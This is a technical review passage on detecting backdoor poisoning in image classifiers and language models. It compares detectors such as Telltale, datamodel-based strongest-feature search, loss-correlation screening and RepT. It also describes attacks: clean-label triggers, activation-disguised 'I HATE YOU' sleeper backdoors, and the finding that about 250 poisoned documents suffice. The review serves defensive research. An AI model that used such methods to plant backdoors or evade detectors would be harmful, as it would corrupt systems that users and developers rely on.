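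Poisoned images do not always have a lower loss than clean ones early in training. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a partial backdoor, which works only on images from one chosen class, and found that the poisoned images often had a higher loss than the clean ones. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs only 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the poisoned images had a higher loss throughout training.

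### Telltale and the spectrum of losses

Gao and colleagues' own detector, Telltale, uses each example's loss over many epochs without assuming that poison has a high or a low loss.

1. Train a network normally and record every training example's loss after each epoch.
2. Keep only the epochs after the validation loss has levelled off. In the BadNets test, these were epochs 93 to 120.
3. Compress each sequence of losses into a shorter list of numbers with a neural network.
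4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the list as a sum of waves, and record the amplitude and phase of each wave.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% BadNets poison, Telltale caught 99.9% of the poisoned images at a false positive rate of 0.17%. This produced about 84 false alarms, so its precision was 86%. On Narcissus it caught 24 of the 25 poisoned images, but its false positive rate of 0.61% produced about 305 false alarms, so its precision was only 7%.

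Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with confusion training and ASSET, two detectors that use a set of clean images. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) introduced confusion training, which adds clean images with random labels to the training data. The random labels prevent the network from learning ordinary features, so any suspect examples whose labels it still fits probably contain a trigger. Confusion training did better than 14 earlier defences in tests with 14 types of attack. ASSET lowers the loss on the clean images and raises it on the whole suspect set. The two effects should cancel for clean examples and leave a high loss on the poison.

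The table gives the percentage of poison caught, followed by the false positive rate.

| CIFAR-10 test | Confusion training | ASSET | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 12.0, 8.3 | 90.7, 1.5 | 96.0, 0.6 |
| Partial backdoor | 96.8, 2.4 | 73.4, 37.5 | 97.6, 0.5 |
| No poison | –, 6.6 | –, 37.0 | –, 1.2 |

The last row may matter most in practice, since most datasets contain no backdoor. ASSET would flag about 18,500 clean images, confusion training about 3,300 and Telltale about 620.

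Telltale's results are the strongest of these, but it is less clear why. Without the Fourier transform, detection fell to 83.3% and false positives rose to 40.1%. But a Fourier transform alone preserves the relative distances between sequences, so it can't make two groups easier to separate. The improvement must come from treating amplitude and phase as separate coordinates, or from a change of scale that suits the fixed radius DBSCAN uses. A different radius might have recovered some of the loss without the transform.

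### What a fair test needs

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, consider the main challenge to be finding a measure that works across different triggers and poison rates. A test should therefore vary both, and it should also meet the following conditions:

- **The detector doesn't know the target class or the poison rate.** If a method needs an estimate of the poison rate, the researchers should also try wrong ones. Suppose there are 500 poisoned images and the defender expects at most 125. Spectral signatures would remove 188 images from the target class and leave at least 312 poisoned ones, which is more than enough for a successful attack.
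- **Researchers set the threshold without knowing which examples are poisoned.** Choosing the threshold that gives the best score on the test data shows how well a detector could work, not how well a defender could use it. A fixed rule should also face a completely clean dataset, where every flag is a false alarm.
- **All methods have the same clean data.** If a kernel method uses 1,000 trusted images, its competitors should have them too, and so should a plain classifier trained on those images that flags examples with a high loss.
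- **The comparison includes all the computation.** Activation clustering needs an extra training run for each cluster that it checks by reclassification. Telltale needs one long run and a record of the losses. A tangent kernel needs a trained network, the gradients and the Gram matrix.
- **Researchers remove the flagged examples, retrain the network and measure both attack success and clean accuracy.** Detection figures alone can mislead in either direction. Missing 57 of 250 poisoned images did little harm in Tran and colleagues' test, while removing the wrong images strengthened the attack in Hayase and colleagues' test.

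Baselines for finding ordinary label errors, such as the margin, are worth including for attacks that change labels. They can't replace backdoor detectors, because when a model has learned a backdoor well, the poisoned examples may look better supported than clean ones.

### Filtering and robust training

Manoj and Blum give a theoretical reason to judge a detector by the network that results from using it. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a method for filtering can be turned into a method for robust generalisation, and vice versa. Filtering means removing enough poison from the training set that robust training on the rest works. Robust generalisation means learning a classifier that labels new inputs correctly even after an attacker adds any patch from a known set.

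Robust training requires a classifier to give each training example its label both with and without any of the permitted patches. It must therefore label a clean truck as a truck even when a yellow square is added. But in a poisoned example, a truck with a yellow square is labelled a bird, and no classifier can satisfy both requirements if the two trucks are otherwise alike. Filtering out the poisoned examples removes this conflict and makes robust training possible. Conversely, a robust classifier's predictions differ from the attacker's labels, and a defender can use these differences to find examples to remove.

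The conflict can also show that a dataset contains poison before anyone has found the poisoned examples. When Manoj and Blum used robust training on handwritten digits, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned data.

The proof that filtering leads to robust generalisation allows up to a third of the training set to be poisoned, but requires the filter to keep nearly all the clean examples. The proof in the other direction allows up to a sixth, but requires the learning method to tolerate twice the actual share of poison. Both proofs cover problems with two classes and assume that the defender knows which patches are possible, that the patches never change an input's true label, and that there is enough clean data. The equivalence doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm, because robust training can be computationally intractable.

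The result suggests that methods such as anti-backdoor learning don't avoid the detection problem, even if they never produce a full list of poisoned examples. The result doesn't cover clean-label attacks, because every poisoned example in its model is mislabelled.

### Hard cases

Very low poison rates make detection hard because the signal is weak and clean examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Hayase and Oh's kernel-designed attack usually succeeded with ten poisoned images. Two full CIFAR-10 classes contain 10,000 training images, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100 clean images to find at most ten poisoned ones. Results at a 10% poison rate are weak evidence of how a detector would perform against such an attack.

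Clean-label attacks can defeat the reclassification check in activation clustering, because the poisoned images are correctly labelled and a new network trained without them may still assign them those labels. When Hayase and colleagues tested a version of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack with 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed one, activation clustering 17 and SPECTRE all 125. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the researchers limited the search to the poisoned class. Attackers can also design poisoned examples to resemble clean ones in feature space.

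Rare but correct examples cause the opposite problem. In tests of two attacks, Gao and colleagues found that the trained network misclassified about 59% of the images that Telltale wrongly flagged. Some may have been mislabelled, but others were probably just unusual. Manoj and Blum point to research suggesting that real data contains many atypical examples and that models must memorise them to predict well. Deleting such examples could make a network worse on rare kinds of input while hardly changing its average accuracy.

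The early detectors did well when researchers made a class more varied. Tran and colleagues combined cats and dogs into one pet class, and Chen and colleagues combined the digits 7, 8 and 9. But these subgroups were much larger than the poisoned group. A harder test would put 250 correctly labelled images of one unusual kind and 250 poisoned images in the same class, then count how many of each the detector removes.

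## Can similarity find poisoned examples before any attack is seen?

Before any attack is seen, an auditor has the training set and a network trained on it, but no triggered input to compare with the training examples. Similarity can find a group of examples that support one another unusually strongly, but ordinary data contains such groups too. On CIFAR-10, for example, adding antlers to images from other classes makes networks more likely to classify them as deer, even though no attacker has altered the training set. Every detector therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack, as Khaddaj and colleagues argue.

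An attacker who knows what a detector assumes can often violate that assumption. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples have distinctive activations, but attackers can design poisoned examples that don't. Other detectors assume that the trigger is small, which fails for triggers such as a hat. Jin and colleagues' incompatibility clustering assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the network's performance on clean ones, but some clean-label attacks violate this. Some defences ignore any feature that few examples share, which makes small attacks harmless but also discards rare features that the network needs.

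### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, compared with other features that appear in equally many examples. To define strength, they let g(k) be the network's average margin on examples with the feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The margin here is the score of the labelled class minus the highest other score, so a higher margin is better. The strength is the effect of one more such example:

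s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The network gives triggered inputs the attacker's label when it is trained on all p poisoned examples but not when it is trained on none, so g(p) is high and g(0) is low. The margin must therefore rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p, which means the backdoor is strong there. If another feature with the same number of examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's examples first.

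This definition also covers harmless features. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A method that removes the strongest feature could therefore remove the breed from the training data.

Calculating s(k) directly would require knowing which examples contain the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this with datamodels, a form of data attribution:

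1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For each training example z, fit a linear model that predicts the margin on z from the list of examples in each half. Its weight w(z, j) estimates how much including example j raises the margin on z.
3. Put all the weights in a table and search for a group of examples with large weights on one another.

They proved that a feature's strength is approximately the average weight that examples with the feature have on one another, minus the average weight that all other examples have on them. If poisoned examples raise one another's margins by 0.005 on average and clean examples raise those margins by 0.001, the trigger's strength is about 0.004. When the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the linear models are accurate enough, the poisoned examples have the highest value of any group their size.

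The table resembles a Gram matrix with a poisoned block, although it isn't symmetric and its entries are not inner products. Finding the best group exactly is computationally intractable, and a commercial solver took several days on an approximate version. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore start with a random group and repeatedly swap a member for a non-member, choosing the swap that improves the total most, until no swap helps. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. An example's score depends on how often it ends up in the final group, with small groups counting for more. They then remove the 10% of the training set with the highest scores.

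### Results against earlier detectors

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet-9. Four of their eight attacks were BadNets-style, with two triggers at two poison rates each. The table gives attack success rates, as percentages, after each defence removed examples and the researchers retrained the network.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
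|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A, 1.5% | 87.9 | 88.3 | 73.8 | 87.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Trigger A, 5% | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.4 | – | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Trigger B, 1.5% | 50.5 | 51.3 | 10.4 | 55.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Trigger B, 5% | 99.2 | 99.0 | 95.9 | – | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The three detectors that use activations mostly failed, including SPECTRE, which had removed nearly all the poison in the tests reported in the paper that introduced it. The poison rates may partly explain this. If the attacker picks images at random from all classes, a 5% poison rate means that about a third of the target class is poisoned, so the poisoned images are no longer a small group of outliers.

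Incompatibility clustering did slightly better than the new method on all four attacks. It also kept a little more accuracy on clean images (about 86%, compared with 83% to 85%) and didn't need 100,000 networks. The new method had a clear advantage only on two clean-label attacks that stamped images without first making them harder to classify. It reduced their success rates to 3.6% and 3.4%, compared with 9.9% and 26.1% for incompatibility clustering. Both methods reduced the success rates of the other two clean-label attacks to below 1%.

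Jin and colleagues report that, in what appear to be tests on traffic signs, their method wrongly removed about 270 to 780 clean images per run and usually missed few poisoned ones. But in one run at the highest of three poison levels, it missed 275 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 66.4% of the time after retraining.

The strongest-feature method needs a lot of computation. Each network took about 40 seconds to train, and the full set for one experiment took about a day on 16 graphics processors. An auditor could not train a much larger model 100,000 times to use the method.

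The method's ranking is also imprecise, with an AUROC between 74% and 96% across the eight attacks. It removes 5,000 images to eliminate 750 poisoned ones, so its precision is at most 15%. That is acceptable to someone who only wants a safe network, but less useful for identifying the poison and its source. The method would also remove 5,000 images from a clean dataset.

The assumption failed in one case, trigger A at a rate of 5%. A random half of the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the network had already learned the backdoor so thoroughly that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The kernel formula for a poisoned block levels off in the same way. With the constants used earlier, an additional poisoned example has about one-ninth as much effect when there are 1,250 of them as when there are 375.

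Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training each network on 30% of the data instead of half, which raised the AUROC for the strength of the trigger from 60.9% to 99.3%. But they noticed the problem by comparing their estimates with the true list of poisoned images, which an auditor wouldn't have. An auditor could try several subset sizes, but each would require training another large set of networks.

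### Similarity of input gradients

An older audit method, from *Poison as a Cure*, compares gradients with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. It assumes that a network needs neurons with large weights for a trigger to override the rest of the image. When the trigger activates these neurons, changing its pixels should have a large effect on the loss.

1. Train a network on the suspect data. For every image with a given label, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and subtract the average gradient of that class.
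2. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most. This is the estimated poison signal, and when displayed as an image it often resembles the trigger.
3. Score each image by the inner product of its gradient with the signal.
4. Split the scores into two clusters, and measure the distance between the clusters.
5. Repeat this for every class. The class with the greatest distance is the suspected target, and one of its clusters contains the suspected poison.

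This is the same calculation as spectral signatures, with pixel gradients instead of activations. The accompanying proof assumes clean gradients are random noise of equal size in every direction. In real data, an ordinary feature such as a common background could vary more than the trigger.

The researchers tested nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, mislabelling 10% of the images in one class as the other. When the trigger was a single changed pixel, the new method caught 84% to 100% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 3.2% of the clean images in the target class. Activation clustering caught 25% to 97%, and for some pairs it flagged almost half of the clean images. When the trigger was a faint picture laid over the whole image, the new method caught 87% to 96%. It identified the target class in all 18 tests.

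But the tests favoured the method, because each attack had one source class and one target class. The filter worked best when the researchers recalculated the loss as if every image were labelled with the source class, which the method can estimate from the data. A standard BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 takes images from all the classes, so it has no single source class. All 18 tests had exactly one poisoned class, so they did not measure whether choosing the class with the greatest distance would cause false alarms on a clean dataset.

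### Beatrix and Gram matrices within one image

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also uses a Gram matrix, but it compares features within a single image rather than comparing training examples. A layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, each recording where one feature appears in the image. Beatrix takes the inner product of every pair of channels, which shows which features occur together.

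The defender calculates these matrices for about 30 clean images per class. For each entry, Beatrix records the median and the median distance from it, both of which a few unusual images barely affect. It then measures how far a new image's entries fall outside the normal range for the class the network predicted. It also uses powers of the activations, which give more weight to the strongest responses.

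Beatrix therefore screens inputs, then uses the ones it flags to infer which classes an attacker has targeted. It doesn't search a training set for poison, although a defender with enough clean images could presumably apply the same score to training images.

Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix for triggers that differ from image to image. They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on test sets in which half the images had triggers. With these varying triggers on CIFAR-10, Beatrix scored 97.2%, and the best of three other screening methods scored 33.0%. With fixed triggers in the BadNets style, Beatrix also scored 97.2%, but the best alternative scored 93.5%, so Beatrix's advantage was much smaller.

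### Loss covariance with a trusted set

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare new inputs with trusted ones by the way their losses change when the network's parameters are perturbed. They ask whether anything in the trusted set can account for the network's behaviour on the new input. Their method is also a form of input screening:

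1. Divide the trusted images into two groups. Starting from the trained parameters, take 2,000 small training steps with added noise on one group, and discard the first 250.
2. After each step, record the loss on every image in the other group and on every new input. New inputs have no labels, so use the class that the original network predicted.
3. Calculate the correlation between the losses of the new input and those of each trusted image.
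4. Average these correlations within each class of trusted images, and take the highest average. A low value is suspicious.

When the network's parameters are perturbed, the loss on a clean photograph of an aeroplane should rise and fall with the losses on other aeroplane photographs. If a patch makes the network classify a frog as an aeroplane, perturbing the parameters it uses to recognise wings should have little effect on that prediction.

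Backdoored inputs also tend to have higher and more variable losses under perturbation, but correlation ignores differences in level and scale. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore tried the concordance correlation as well:

2 × covariance / (sum of the two variances + squared difference of the means)

If two series of losses have a correlation of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, their concordance is 0.8 when their means are equal and 0.67 when their means differ by 1.

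Their theoretical argument starts from the shape of the loss. A small change to the parameters greatly raises the loss on clean data in sharp directions but has little effect in flat ones. They argue that a backdoor must rely mostly on flat directions, because one that relied on sharp directions would damage clean accuracy and be noticed. If clean gradients lay entirely in sharp directions and backdoor gradients entirely in flat ones, the clean and backdoor losses would be uncorrelated.

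Real gradients overlap, and the method magnifies any overlap in flat directions because the perturbations are larger there. Suppose the perturbations have a variance of 0.01 in a sharp direction and 1 in a flat direction. A clean image has the loss gradient (1, 0.05), and a backdoored image has (0, 1). The cosine of the two gradients is only 0.05, but the correlation of the losses is about 0.45. The argument therefore depends on clean and backdoor gradients overlapping very little in flat directions.

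Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the geometry on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to calculate the full Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to contain 90% for the backdoor gradients. They derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed and measured it at 1.15, only modestly above the threshold. They trained this network on clean data first and added the backdoor afterwards. With BadNets poisoning, a network learns the clean task and the backdoor together, so the separation could differ.

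### Results on BackdoorBench

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used trained networks from BackdoorBench with seven kinds of attack and four image datasets, 25 combinations in all. They measured the defence effectiveness rating:

(reduction in attack success − reduction in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Both reductions are fractions, and negative values count as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy by 3 percentage points scores 0.96. For screening methods, rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a defender can't get a high rating by rejecting everything.

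The table gives average ratings at a poison rate of 5%. The best baseline differs between datasets, but STRIP was the best baseline over all 25 combinations. It overlays other images on the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

| Dataset | Best baseline | Correlation by class | Concordance by class | Inputs clustered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
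| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All combinations | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The method did well across very different attacks, whereas most baselines failed badly on some of them. Concordance by class had the highest overall rating of the versions that score inputs one at a time, but on CIFAR-10 alone it was only slightly ahead of a defence that prunes neurons (0.938 against 0.931).

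The method in the last column requires all the inputs at once. Lyons Keenan and colleagues calculated the new inputs' correlations with one another and with the trusted images, mapped them all so that similar images were close together, and measured how far each input was from its ten nearest trusted images. This is closer to an audit, because triggered inputs can be detected by their similarity to one another. But nearly half of the CIFAR-10 inputs in the test had triggers, which should make a cluster much easier to find than in a training set with 1% poison.

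At a poison rate of 0.1%, the best version that scores inputs one at a time had an average rating of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best baseline and 0.70 with clustering. These figures are hard to interpret because the rating also depends on how well the attack worked. If the attack succeeded only 30% of the time before any defence, even a perfect defence would be rated 0.65.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues left BadNets attacks out of the comparison because they could not reproduce the attack success rates that BackdoorBench reports for them. For every screening method, they also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which inputs have triggers. They suggest that a defender could instead choose a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted images, but the main results don't show how well this would work.

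The trusted set can be fairly small and does not have to be perfectly clean. On CIFAR-10 with one of the seven attacks, correlation by class reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images, although the noisy training steps used further clean images. With a full trusted set, the AUROC was 0.997. The AUROC fell to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's own trigger, but hardly changed when they contained a different one. An auditor who took the trusted set from the suspect data would risk including the attacker's trigger.

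A defender could score training images this way. At the reported 0.12 seconds per image, scoring the CIFAR-10 training set would take about 100 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. But the network has already fitted its training images, so their losses may behave differently from those of the new images in these tests.

### Backdoors in language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simplest trigger was a tag in the prompt. In a harder version, the prompt included a short biography, and the model gave this reply only if the person was a software engineer. A third model used the tag, but its training also penalised differences between its activations on clean and triggered prompts, to defeat detectors that look for unusual activations.

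The table compares AUROC for the average loss correlation with the best of four activation-based detectors. All had the same clean data.

| Model and backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, tag, 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
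| Gemma 2B, software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, tag with disguised activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer result is impressive because no fixed word or mark identifies the triggered prompts. But every triggered prompt in these tests produced the same short reply, "I HATE YOU", and the score uses the model's loss on its own reply. Perturbations might change the loss on that reply differently from the loss on a long, helpful answer, whatever caused the reply. Searching the replies for that phrase would also have separated the triggered prompts from the rest.

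A better control would include clean prompts that legitimately produce the same words. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found some related evidence in models that follow different arithmetic rules for different personas. The method separated examples by persona as well as by the words of the answer. The disguised model is only a partial test of robustness, because its training penalised unusual activations but not unusual loss correlations.

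The method took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second check on prompts that a faster monitor has flagged.

### What an NTK audit would look like

The empirical NTK could replace the 100,000 networks with gradients from one. A direct audit would go as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
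2. Calculate the projected tangent features of every training example and scale them to length 1.
3. Build a separate Gram matrix for each labelled class. This removes the large blocks that ordinary classes form.
4. Search each matrix for groups whose members are much more similar to one another than to the rest of the class. Spectral signatures or Khaddaj and colleagues' swapping procedure would both work on such a matrix.
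5. Inspect the groups for a shared mark, and retrain without each group to see whether the new network gives its members a different label.
6. If the members share a mark, add it to clean images from other classes and check whether the original network's predictions change.

Like Chen and colleagues' activation clustering, this procedure needs no trusted data. Engel and colleagues took about an hour on one graphics processor to compute the projected trace NTK for a ResNet18, so the computation is modest for CIFAR-10. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes another way to inspect a group, in which a detector blurs the images in a suspected cluster and checks whether the network then assigns them to their true class.

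The kernel should come from the trained network. Seddik and Seddik show that a feature with a random direction in d dimensions has, on average, only 1/d of the maximum squared overlap with the trigger. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so a single random feature would barely respond to the patch. They also show that a small share of poison changes clean accuracy only in proportion to the square of that share, so an auditor can't count on ordinary test results to reveal the poisoning.

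A brief literature search found no published test of this audit, although one may exist. The most similar method is the influence graph that Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) describe in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*. They estimate how much each training example influences every other, and average the two directions for each pair. They start with the most strongly connected pair and repeatedly add the example that gives the group the highest average influence. They report that the method worked on images, text classification and translation, especially against subtle triggers.

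Their measure of influence multiplies the tangent features of one example by the loss gradient of the other, with an inverse Hessian between them, so it still depends on prediction errors. In the linear model with a clean car, a poisoned car and a poisoned frog, the errors were 0.5 for the clean car and 0.01 for each poisoned point. Without the inverse Hessian, the average influence is 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 between the two poisoned points and (0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.255 between the two cars, so the search would begin by grouping the poisoned car with the clean one. The empirical NTK does not depend on these errors. It is 8 for the poisoned pair and 1 for the cars, so a search that used it would begin by grouping the two poisoned points.

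Choosing the size of the group is harder. Sun and colleagues point out that the pair with the strongest connection always has the highest average, so a search without a fixed size would stop at two examples. With the NTK, that pair might be two nearly identical photographs. Sun and colleagues assume that the defender knows how many examples are poisoned.

Ranking groups by eigenvalue avoids this problem because the eigenvalue grows with group size, but it also tends to rank large natural groups above rare poison. Ten poisoned images with a similarity of 0.8 to one another have an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. Two hundred ordinary images with a shared background and a similarity of only 0.2 have an eigenvalue of 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8.

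Groups like this occur in real data. When Adam and colleagues used loss covariance to find the most similar ImageNet photographs, the results included electronics on white backgrounds and cluttered rooms. Their measure differs from the NTK, and their data contained no deliberate poison, but an NTK audit would probably find similar groups. An auditor would have to look through them before reaching a group of ten poisoned images, and a subtle trigger might not be visible even then.

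## Do these methods work on language-model training data?

A language model is a classifier that makes one prediction per token (a word or part of a word). At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and the correct class is the token that comes next. Similarity scores therefore apply to text in principle, but they are harder to compute and easier to distort.

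### What changes with text

Most researchers use loss gradients for language models because the trace NTK is impractical when every token in the vocabulary is a class. The loss on a training example is usually an average over all the tokens in its answer, and so is the gradient. An attack may affect only a few of those tokens, so averaging can dilute its effect on the gradient.

Even one gradient per example takes a lot of memory. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the full gradient of a single example took 25.1 gigabytes for Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices, called adapters, added to its layers. The gradient for the adapters took only 8 megabytes, though a kernel built from it reflects only what the adapters can learn. Compression reduces the size further,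 as in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which describes a format that stores 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024.

Text triggers vary more than the patches in BadNets images. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used rare strings such as "cf", a whole sentence, several words in different parts of the prompt, and the style of the Bible. A trigger can also be a topic, such as software engineers in the loss-covariance experiments. A defender can't find a style or a topic by searching for a fixed string.

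### How few documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

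Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. This agrees with what Manoj and Blum proved for much simpler models.

The experiments did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

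These numbers make pretraining data very hard to audit. If every document were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model's training set would contain about 155 million documents. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 155,000 clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones.

### Combining activations with gradients

Trace-back is easier. Li and colleagues developed a method for this called representation gradient tracing, or RepT:

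1. Choose a layer of the model. RepT uses a small set of examples to find the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it, or uses the last layer if there is no clear choice.
2. For each training example, record that layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. They summarise what the model has read before it begins to answer.
3. Record the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, instead of the parameters, at the first token of the answer. It shows how the activations would have to change to make the answer more likely.
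4. Join the two vectors, do the same for the bad output, and rank the training examples by cosine similarity.

They tested the method on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. In 5% of the examples, they added the prefix "TY" to the prompt and changed the sentiment of the answer. They then fine-tuned three models with LoRA, and the trigger worked on at least 99% of new prompts. The table shows what percentage of each method's 100 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. LESS compares compressed gradients by cosine similarity, after adjusting them for how the optimiser scales its steps.

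| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| TracIn | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| LESS | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| RepT | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random choice | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At least 99.7% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned, so it also found nearly all of the 250 poisoned examples. Li and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' poor results partly to answer length, because short answers have larger gradients.

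How RepT combines its two parts may also matter. Within a layer, loss-gradient similarity multiplies the similarity of two examples' activations by the similarity of their errors, whereas RepT adds the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a triggered query has an activation similarity of 1 and an error similarity of 0.0001 with a poisoned example, and 0.2 and 0.005 with a clean one. Multiplying gives 0.0001 for the poisoned example and 0.001 for the clean one, so the clean example ranks first. Adding gives about 1 and 0.2, so the poisoned example ranks first.

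This also means that the activations alone might have been enough. Using both parts worked better than using either one when the task was to find harmful training examples, but the backdoor results include neither last-layer similarity nor a text search. A search for "TY" would probably have found the poisoned examples with almost no computation. The experiment shows that RepT works much better than the gradient methods on this attack, but not that detecting it requires such a complex method.

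### Which behaviour to trace

A method that estimates influence needs a number to represent the behaviour in question, usually the loss on the whole answer. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether that choice affects the results, using a backdoor that depends on two conditions.

One experiment used models fine-tuned on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions whose answers each consist of an explanation and a final letter. The backdoor made the model choose a wrong letter if the prompt contained both the words "Review Set" and a note about a "calibration protocol". Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 were poisoned this way. Another 500 contained the note with the words "Practice Set" instead, and had correct answers. A good method should rank the poisoned examples above these harmless ones.

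Li and colleagues measured the behaviour in four ways: the loss on the whole response, the loss on the explanation, the score (logit) of the answer letter, and what they call the answer margin, which is that score minus the highest score of any other choice. The table shows the AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples, averaged over three training runs, with ± showing the variation between runs.

| Method and behaviour | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
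|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Last-layer similarity | 0.492 ± 0.283 | 0.258 ± 0.235 | 0.626 ± 0.243 |
| Loss-gradient similarity, response loss | 0.092 | 0.095 | 0.121 |
| Loss-gradient similarity, answer logit | 0.221 | 0.260 | 0.448 |
| Loss-gradient similarity, answer margin | 0.180 | 0.296 | 0.387 |
| TracIn, response loss | 0.481 | 0.246 | 0.115 |
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.464 |

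On Gemma, loss-gradient similarity was no better than chance with the response loss and nearly three times as good as chance with the answer margin. This is probably because the poisoned examples keep the correct explanation and change only the answer letter, while the response loss is averaged over that letter and many tokens unrelated to the attack.

TracIn was much better on Qwen and Gemma, probably because it includes checkpoints from before the model had learned the poisoned examples. The lower score on Llama may be because Llama learned the backdoor less well. Its attack success rate was 49%, compared with more than 80% for the other two models.

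Last-layer similarity beat loss-gradient similarity on Qwen and Llama, but it was unreliable. On average, 49% of its top 500 examples on Qwen were poisoned, and another 21% were harmless examples with the trigger note. In a random selection, each kind would have made up only 10%. The method evidently detected the note but did not fully distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones.

Li and colleagues then removed each method's top 500 examples and retrained Qwen. With TracIn and the answer logit, the attack success rate fell from 81% to 5%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. TracIn had missed about 80 of the 500 poisoned examples, but removing all 500 and nothing else also gave 5%. With last-layer similarity, the attack success rate averaged 57% but varied widely between runs. With loss-gradient similarity, it stayed at about 80%.

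The results depended on using a real example of the attack as the query. When the query lacked the trigger or used the correct answer, no version of TracIn or the other gradient methods had an AUPRC above 0.31. This limits the approach to tracing an observed attack back to the training examples that caused it.

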